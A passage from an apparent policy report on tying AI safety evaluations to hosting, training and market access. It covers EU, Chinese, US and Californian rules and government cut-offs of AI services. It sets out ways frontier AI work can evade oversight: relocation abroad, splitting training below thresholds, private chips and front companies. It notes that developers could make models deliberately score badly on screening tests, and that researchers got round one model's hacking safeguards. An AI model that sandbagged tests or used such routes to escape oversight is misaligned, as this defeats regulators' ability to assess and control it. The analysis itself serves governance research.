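| 4 | The service has full control over its software supply chain, without foreign interference |

None of these requirements concerns what a hosted model can do. A European cloud company could run an untested model at level 4, a level that an American company could fail to reach even if its model were thoroughly tested. In explaining the proposal, the Commission leaves AI safety to the AI Act and says that the Act does not cover sovereignty. The proposal therefore does not appear to add a safety evaluation as a condition for hosting AI.

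It could still make such a condition easier to enforce later. If public bodies had to use data centres in the EU, inspectors could reach more machines. If the owners were also European, foreign governments would find it harder to order them to refuse an inspection. The Commission could also extend the duty to assess sovereignty risks to private companies in some sectors.

It is uncertain how much computing would move. The Commission estimates that only 1 per cent of public services need level 4. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for Open Future, Irion (2026) argues that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up a European alternative. By contrast, several companies outside the EU consider the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Parliament and the member states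 still have to negotiate the text, and the target for final adoption is late 2027, according to Mondaq.

### China's checks before launch

China has gone further than the EU in requiring approval before a product reaches the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images or other content for people in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators include public chatbots in this category. In practice, a company submits its model to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can ask for changes. The company launches the product once the filing has gone through.

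The first technical standard for these assessments, from February 2024, requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The company draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones. The forbidden content includes calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and violations of privacy.

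The procedure tests the model's answers, so it may reveal little about whether an agent could break into a hospital's network. It also serves political censorship, and a government copying it would have to separate that purpose from safety. But it shows that a state can make hundreds of companies submit documents and test results before launch.

China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" require app stores to help with enforcement by checking an app's security assessment and filing. Deep synthesis includes AI-generated text, images, sound and video. If either document is missing, the store can refuse or remove the app. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store in the summer of 2023, shortly before China's generative AI rules took effect.

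Cloud companies must instead check that a website or app has a general registration with the telecommunications ministry before they connect it to the internet. That registration identifies the operator but includes no test results for the model. No known national rule requires an ordinary cloud host to check the AI filing as well.

The rules on generative AI also apply to services hosted abroad if they are available to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration can ask the relevant organisations to take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice can mean blocking it. China can do this more easily than most countries because it already filters foreign websites. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so a Chinese developer could run a powerful model internally, or sell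 it only to foreigners, without having to follow the rules.

### What a government tests before it buys

A government that buys AI can ask for an evaluation without passing a new law on private companies. Current practice is far from this. Under the traditional procedure of the US Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the best-known scheme for approving cloud services, an independent assessor checks a service against a list of security controls. The list has 156 controls for low-impact services, 323 for moderate-impact services and 410 for high-impact services. An overhaul that began in 2025 replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks.

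The assessor examines safeguards such as passwords, encryption, backups and plans for responding to attacks, and tries to break into the service. The provider must then keep scanning for weaknesses and repairing them. At the high level, it must also keep the government's data and services in places under US jurisdiction, so part of the scheme depends on location.

Suppose an agency wants to use a chatbot to summarise tax records. FedRAMP can give the agency good reason to think that the records will be hard to steal. But the standard controls do not require anyone to find out whether the model could help design a biological weapon, whether it would hide its mistakes, or whether it would attack another company's servers to finish a task.

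A government could add those tests to its contracts and apply them to a model hosted anywhere. But if it bought the model through a cloud platform, the platform might be the only company to sign the contract. The platform would then have to get the results from the developer and confirm that the government was using the version that was tested. The developer could also offer the government a safer version while selling another to everyone else, unless the contract covered both.

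### Duties on the developer itself

A rule on development can cover a model before anyone buys it. California's SB 53, for example, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and periodically send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The law does not require them to submit their models for government testing.

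Californian courts would still have jurisdiction over a developer based in California that trained its model in Malaysia. The state would have more trouble with a foreign company that had no staff or business in California. Without the cloud provider's records, it would also struggle to prove that a hidden training run had crossed the threshold, and the provider might be under another government's authority.

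### One model in three countries

Suppose a developer in country A trains a model there with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then runs the model on rented chips in country B and sells online subscriptions to people in country C, where it has no staff or machines. The table shows what each government could do if it passed the necessary law.

| Ground for the evaluation | Who can demand it | Who can enforce it | What remains uncovered |
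|---|---|---|---|
| Development above a threshold | A | A's regulator and courts | Models below the threshold and developers based elsewhere |
| Hosting for training | A | The operator of the training site | Copies of the finished model in B |
| Hosting for inference | B | The cloud provider in B | Copies on machines outside B |
| Offering the model in a market | C | C's regulator, with help from platforms or app stores | Models that nobody offers in C |
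| Selling to the government | C's purchasing agency | The agency, by refusing or ending the contract | Sales to everyone else |

If only C has a law, it can demand that the developer provide the weights and access to the machines. The developer can send the weights, but needs the cloud provider's permission to let inspectors examine hardware in B. If the developer refuses to cooperate at all, C can fine it and order it to stop selling. C may then have to tell app stores to remove the product, or ask B to have the cloud provider close the developer's account.

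A hosting condition in B would therefore make C's rule easier to enforce, but would add little to the cost of disobeying it. In the earlier example, a developer that abandoned its customers in C would lose $50 million. If B also excluded it, moving the computers would cost another $5 million. B's rule helps enforcement because somebody in B can stop the machines even if the developer ignores C.

The governments could also share one evaluation, much as Australia's parliamentary committee suggested for developers that train offshore. If B and C accepted A's result, the developer would pay $20 million once instead of up to three times.

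A model that the developer uses only inside its own company is much harder for C to regulate. Suppose the developer runs such a model in B, and an agent based on it hacks a hospital in C. C's market rule probably does not apply, because nobody has offered the model there. The EU AI Act also covers a foreign AI system if people in the EU use its output, but a hack is hardly use in the ordinary sense. C can investigate the attack as a crime once somebody notices it. Only A or B could have required an evaluation beforehand, and B could have done so only if its hosting condition covered internal use.

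## How development and use can move out of reach

Hosting conditions and market rules both need someone the government can put pressure on, such as a cloud provider or a developer with local customers. AI work can get beyond these people's control in five ways:

- A developer moves the work to a country without the rule.
- A developer buys its own chips, so no cloud provider checks it.
- A developer spreads the work over several providers or sites, and each sees only part of it.
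- Better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute than the rule assumes.
- A developer publishes a model's weights, and other people run it on their own machines.

Developers do most of these things for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. A government therefore cannot simply forbid them or treat them as signs of guilt.

### Relocation abroad

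The best evidence that developers will move large amounts of AI work comes from China, although the cause was a chip shortage, not a safety rule. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that data centres in South-East Asia have rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers since the United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022. Nobody seems to know how much of China's AI compute comes from remote access. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the share could be a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. IAPS cites figures suggesting that remote access would add 60 per cent to China's own supply, which implies that the share is already about 38 per cent (0.6 ÷ 1.6).

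Many Chinese companies train their models abroad, where they can use better chips, and run the finished models at home, as the Chinese magazine Caijing reported in August 2026. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data-centre capacity rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts, though not all of this is for Chinese customers. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training its models on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get round US export controls.

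An evaluation requirement might drive away fewer developers than chip restrictions do. A company that cannot buy the best chips at home has a much stronger reason to leave than one that has to spend $20 million on a test and the delay it causes. But once a company has contracts and staff abroad, moving more work there is cheaper, so its home government has less leverage when it introduces the next rule.

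Developers may also leave before a rule takes effect. In early November 2026, Chinese companies were trying to reserve foreign computing capacity because they expected new American restrictions, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. The restrictions came within days. By 1 December, Nvidia had told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, and Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* predicts a slowdown in the region's data-centre industry.

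The United States could apply its controls to AI work that had moved abroad because the work still ran on American-designed chips. Australia or Malaysia could not do the same. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* say even the American rule has gaps, since Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States. That gap would matter less for a safety rule, because American inspectors can enter data centres on American soil.

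### Privately owned hardware

A government can impose the duties of a cloud provider on a developer that owns its data centre, as Heim and colleagues suggest, but it first has to find the data centre. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that nobody can hide a data centre large enough for frontier training.

Smaller collections of chips are harder to trace. A chip maker knows its first buyer, but may not know who has the chips after a resale. The Business Times reports that a US-blacklisted Chinese university with close military ties bought Nvidia's H200 chips in October 2026. According to Business Standard, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US law bars from export to China. The companies could have rented those chips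 abroad or obtained smuggled ones, and a government that cannot tell which would not know whether to question a cloud provider or a smuggler.

Private hardware also becomes more useful as models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models that fit on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*). Someone who runs such a model at home does not appear in any cloud provider's records.

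### Training across several sites

Developers have traditionally trained large models in one place because the chips constantly exchange results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two alternatives. In distributed training, one company coordinates the work across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many people or companies contribute chips over the internet, with no one in overall control.

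Both methods usually give each site its own copy of the model and a share of the data. The sites train their copies separately and periodically combine the changes. Newer algorithms let them combine the changes less often, in many cases by a factor of up to 500, so slower connections are enough. However, the copies diverge during separate training, so the combined model learns less from the same amount of compute.

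Frontier developers already train models across multiple data centres. Google did so for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, although the distances between their data centres are not public. Kryś and colleagues expect this to become more common because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, which found that a company could feasibly link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts. Each would draw about 435 megawatts, more than half of what the hardware at Abilene needs, so a government could still find all of them.

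Decentralised projects have produced much smaller models. By mid-2025 start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, but these did worse on tests than other models of similar size. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, followed in 2026. Its machines spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing instead of waiting for data, according to Rahman. This is a technical success, but Kimi K3 has almost 40 times as many parameters. Google researchers have developed a training method that can mix different types of chip and keep going when some fail.

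Rahman's simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could exceed the compute thresholds in existing laws by splitting training across sites too small to fall under the registration rules researchers have proposed. In the simulation, this method is much less efficient for the largest models. The results are extrapolated from published experiments, and no developer is known to have trained a frontier model this way.

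Distributed training makes it harder for any one host to stop a project. If a developer trains a model across three countries and one of them shuts down its site, training can continue more slowly at the other two. A fully decentralised project might not have a company that a government could order to stop. Kryś and colleagues note that no training project is fully decentralised yet, though some start-ups are aiming for this.

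*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a more sceptical view from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which he thinks is unrealistic at best. His argument is persuasive if the aim is to control every use of AI, but weaker for frontier training, because spreading the work over more sites does not reduce the number of chips it takes. A developer that needs 100,000 chips still has to buy them and find the electricity to run them, even if it splits them across ten sites.

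### Falling compute needs

A compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less. If the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of g each year, the amount needed after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the amount needed at the start. The table shows what happens to a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. The last column shows when it would drop to 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act.

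| Annual reduction | Compute after one year | Compute after two years | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 months |

In the earlier example, 10,000 chips took 289 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. After two years, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 32 days at the threefold rate, or eight days at the sixfold rate.

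The rate at which the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. The reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable because it had so few examples.

Another approach is to test individual improvements in training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that these improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360 over a decade, or a factor of 2.3 a year. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a factor of 22,000, or 2.7 a year. For very small models, trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the reduction over the decade may have been only 20-fold.

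Most of the progress came from two changes. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. They also found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Nobody knows when another change of that size will come, so a government could not safely write a law that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year.

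Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores show that training compute can be a poor predictor of what a model can do, although all the compute figures are estimates and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | No |
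| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | Yes |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly 1/86 of the compute. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are both much more capable than GPT-4, but of the three, only GPT-4 is estimated to be above the EU's compute threshold. The European Commission could designate the other two individually.

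More efficient methods also help developers with the largest clusters. If the compute needed falls to a third, a developer that still uses 10²⁶ FLOP can build a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10²⁶. Kryś and colleagues expect the large cloud companies to copy any useful innovation quickly and stay ahead. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. OpenAI needed its largest training run so far to build Astra, and UK AISI and CAISI found that the best American models were well ahead of Kimi K3 at cyberattacks.

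Some models trained with less compute may also depend on models trained with more, through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale. If models trained with less compute rely on distillation, most new capabilities will still appear first in models that took a great deal of compute. A compute threshold could then cover the first model able to help design a biological weapon but miss later ones that took less compute to train.

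### Open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and copies can run on private systems that nobody monitors, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Publishing weights also has benefits. A hospital, for example, could use the model without sending patient data to the developer, and could keep using it even if the developer discontinued it.

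How much open release can weaken a hosting rule depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. Epoch AI, CAISI and AISI have measured this gap in different ways.

| Source and date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
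| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests explains some of the difference. V4 Pro appeared to be only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the true gap would be close to CAISI's estimate of eight. But the post adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside hosts, where the models may not perform at their best.

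Even a model that is months behind the leading models can be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

A hosting condition can still cover companies that offer open-weight models as a service. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can do this, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. A government could make the largest of these companies check each model, but it could not do the same with a user who runs one at home. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export law can still work after a model is published, but only at the right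 chokepoints.

An evaluation is most useful before publication, when the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American developers publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations. In return, antitrust law would allow them to cooperate on security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not cover open models.

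### Why inference is harder to control than training

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy may take only a handful. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters take up 1,050 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips, such as Nvidia's H200, has 1,128 gigabytes. The model just about fits, with 78 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would need at least 20 of these chips at one byte per parameter.

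Rules designed for training do not cover hardware on this scale. The strictest registration proposal that Rahman discusses applies only above the computing power of 16 H100s. It would not cover a server with eight H200s, which have about the same peak speed as H100s. The American limit of November 2026 is equal to about 750 H100s, so 93 such servers would fall below it.

Running the model can also be cheap. AISI estimates that one full-length attempt to take over its simulated company network cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. With Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5, which got about as far, it cost $85.

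If a host shuts down one copy of a model, the user can load the same weights on another machine, even a distant one. Distance adds delay, which is a problem for a voice assistant, but a criminal planning a cyberattack may not mind waiting an extra second for each reply.

Serving many users or agents takes far more hardware. If an eight-chip server produces 2,000 tokens a second in total and each agent needs 50 tokens a second, the server can run 40 agents at once. A company running a million agents at once would need 25,000 of these servers, or 200,000 chips, about twice as many as OpenAI used to train Astra. A government could find and regulate a fleet of that size as easily as a large training site.

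A harmful operation might need much less hardware. At the same invented rate, the 1,200 agents that METR counted in the Hugging Face attack would need 30 servers, or 240 chips, to all run at once. A hosting condition for inference could therefore cover the biggest commercial services but miss some groups of agents able to cause serious harm.

### Aggregated reporting

A developer that spreads its work over several providers can exceed a compute threshold without any of them noticing. For example, if it used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each of four providers, its total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶. The government can ask all the providers to report to one office. If each reported customers that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the office could add up the figures and ask the developer what it was doing.

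The office would also receive many reports about businesses that had done nothing unusual. A popular chatbot running on four clouds could use as much compute as a large training run. To tell the two apart, the office might need to know which other machines each customer's chips exchange data with, and how much. Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring this, but say it will be difficult unless providers share information. Developers would worry about their secrets, since competitors or foreign spies who obtained the office's records would learn who was training what.

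Adding up providers' reports does not help if the developer uses front companies, its own chips or a foreign provider that does not report. Rahman therefore recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. Employees may know that work on one model is spread across several sites even when none of the providers do. The lower the registration threshold, though, the more universities and ordinary businesses would have to register.

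### Triggers based on capability

A government that no longer trusts compute thresholds can regulate models by their capabilities. China's draft export controls of October 2026 use both criteria. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that they cover models with at least two trillion parameters, models that reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and models among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The draft does not require a safety evaluation because its aim is to control technology exports.

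The draft restrictions, which were not final in October, could still reduce open-weight releases. They would not apply to access through apps and websites, but a developer might need approval to send the weights of its best models abroad. Kimi K3 is above the size limit, so Moonshot could need permission to publish a successor of the same size.

A model's rank is a poor measure of its danger. If a model in eighth place can break into company networks, it can still do so after five better models appear and it drops to thirteenth. A fixed standard, such as success at a particular simulated attack, avoids this problem. But as compute needs fall, more developers, including small ones, will reach that standard. If testing cost $4 million per model, as in the earlier example, testing 50 models would cost $200 million.

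A short, cheap test could reduce the cost of evaluating models. The government could require it for every model above a low compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and reserve the full evaluation for models that score well. Developers would then have a reason to make their models score badly, so the government would need to run the short test itself or check the results. Dangerous models below the threshold would still be missed.

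### International agreement

An agreement between host countries would deal with relocation most directly. Heim and colleagues think a scheme based on cloud providers can succeed only if many countries adopt it, because AI work would otherwise move to places with less oversight. The countries would not need identical laws, as long as each required an evaluation and accepted the others' results.

In a later census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 24 countries whose public clouds have chips suited to training. An agreement between far fewer countries might be enough for the largest training runs, since all six sites in the earlier table are in the United States. The agreement would have to include China to last, because Chinese companies are building their own chips and publishing some of the best open-weight models.

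Rahman describes a much stricter treaty, proposed in 2025 by Scher and colleagues, that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor smaller runs down to 10²² FLOP. The ban would have prevented every model in the table of Epoch AI's scores, including the two efficient Chinese ones. That would be an enormous sacrifice, because companies would also lose useful models that had harmed nobody. The ban would also weaken over time. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, then after two years developers could stay within the limit and build models that had previously taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

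The United States and China, the two most important members, also have poor relations. Analysts quoted by The Straits Times expect more American controls on compute and warn that Chinese retaliation could damage a fragile trade truce. Each government would have to let the other check its largest data centres, although both treat AI as a matter of national security. They do at least measure training in similar terms, since China's draft and California's SB 53 both use 10²⁶ FLOP.

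Any country that stayed outside the agreement could advertise itself as the one place without an evaluation, and it would become more attractive as others joined. Members could refuse to sell it chips, but that would work only while it could not make good chips itself or buy them elsewhere.

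## Cut-offs, foreign control and the misuse of hosting power

A developer that would accept a safety test might still move abroad if it feared that a government could cut it off for other reasons. Cloud companies and governments have cut off several customers since 2025. The cases differ in who made the decision, under what authority, how much warning the customer got and what chance it had to appeal.

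### Microsoft's customers in Israel and The Hague

In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm. In September the company disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

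No government is known to have ordered Microsoft to disable services to the Israeli defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, based the decision on Microsoft's terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. He wrote that Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's files but had found from its own business records that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services. The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft told the ministry what it was disabling, but Smith did not mention any way to appeal.

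The unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, without waiting for the result, and planned to transfer them to AWS, according to the Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. A developer under investigation could move a model even faster, since a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the 1,050-gigabyte model in the earlier example in 14 minutes. Advance notice is fair to customers, but it also gives a dangerous customer time to move the model elsewhere.

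In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, and its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. American companies may not provide services to sanctioned people without permission. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and switched to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court. Both statements could be true, because a provider can cut off one official without closing the institution's account.

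Khan could ask the US Treasury to take him off the list, or go to an American court, but the sanctions would apply in the meantime. By October 2025 the International Criminal Court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package. The Netherlands, which hosts the ICC, had no formal part in the American decision.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

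US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the events that followed.

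On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. On 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic commercially.

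Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude and sell cloud services to the military. But the formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March excluded it only from supplying national-security systems. None of the three cloud companies is known to have stopped hosting Claude, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the first partners to receive Anthropic's Mythos model in April. Judge Rita Lin later ruled that Hegseth had no legal power to impose the "secondary boycott" he had announced.

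The letter took effect immediately and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal, but Anthropic went to court instead. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that in March Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court and observed that the department "could just stop using Claude". In August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

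The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new Claude model before approving it. The military therefore already had something close to a hosting condition with an evaluation, and the memorandum did not explain why this was insufficient.

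Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion by two votes to one, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage by "an adversary", whereas the second covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority thought that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation even if Anthropic meant well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

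Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to it, because the court has reversed similar rulings before.

### The June export order

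The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 affected many more people because it took a commercial model away from ordinary customers. Anthropic had released the model, Fable 5, on 9 June as a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about it on 11 June. Amazon is both Anthropic's cloud provider and one of its largest investors, so it had no obvious reason to want the model withdrawn.

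The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to repair the flaw or withdraw the models. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). By 10 pm Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for everyone.

The order required a licence rather than banning the models, but the requirement covered any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off the models for Americans too, because it could not tell which users were American. Know-your-customer checks might have let it keep serving Americans, which would have made the order less damaging, but they would also make such orders easier for a government to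 use.

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown interprets the order as treating online access to a model as an export. That contradicted the department's advice on cloud services, which was still on its website. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the stated reason for the order was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government is not known to have published a technical assessment that contradicts it.

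On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Commerce wrote in its letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The order therefore seems to have given the government some leverage over later models. Commerce withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after about two and a half weeks, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the withdrawal.

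No court ruled on whether the order was legal. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

### Orders from a foreign parent or supplier

Users in Canada or Japan lost Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington, regardless of their own governments' views of the model. The same can happen to a model that runs on machines in the user's own country. Suppose Malaysia tests a model and approves it for a data centre in Johor that belongs to an American cloud company. The US government could order the company to stop the service, and engineers in the United States could close the account remotely. Malaysia could fine the company's local subsidiary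 or seize the building, but it might end up with machines that nobody there could log in to. If Malaysia wiped the machines and installed its own software, it could run an open-weight model, but it could run a closed model only if it had the weights.

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company. India had not imposed those sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Microsoft's large business in India may have given it a reason to settle quickly, and a small country's courts might not have had the same effect.

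A foreign government can sometimes cut off access without a formal order. Weeks before the June letter, the US government asked Anthropic to stop a global telecommunications company from using Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so, according to a source quoted by Herrera and Nolan. Other news accounts identified the company as SK Telecom of South Korea, which US officials reportedly suspected of links to China. SK Telecom said the suspicion was baseless. It is unclear whether the company had any chance to reply before it lost access.

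A chip supplier has less control over a data centre than a parent company does, at least at first. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, so it cannot turn off those it has already delivered. But it can withhold repairs, support or the next generation of chips. The November rule uses a Malaysian data centre's dependence on these to limit how much computing it can rent to a Chinese developer, even if Malaysia has approved the developer's model.

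### Data embassies

Some host countries give up authority voluntarily. A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that the host country treats somewhat like a foreign embassy. Estonia agreed with Luxembourg in 2017 to set one up there, so that its government could keep working if an attack disabled its computers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission.

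Other countries have adapted the idea to attract business. A 2018 Bahraini law puts foreign cloud customers' data under the law of their home country. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would create three kinds of "hub": a foreign government's own data centre, a data centre run by a company under an agreement with a foreign government, and a service in which an ordinary provider stores customers' data under a chosen foreign law. Saudi Arabia hopes to attract investment by giving customers less reason to fear that its officials would read or seize their data.

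A host that makes this bargain gives up the powers it would need to enforce an evaluation requirement. If an American developer trained a model in a Saudi hub under American law, Saudi inspectors might need American permission to enter the building or see the weights. The Saudi government could still cut off the electricity, but doing that to a foreign government's data centre would cause a diplomatic crisis.

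The host could avoid this by putting the evaluation in the agreement. For example, it could require the developer to submit each frontier model to CAISI and share the results before running the model in the hub. The host would have to negotiate this before construction.

### What a sovereign cloud controls

Sellers of sovereign-cloud services promise a country more control over its computing, but they use the term for very different products. The table compares these products by what they control.

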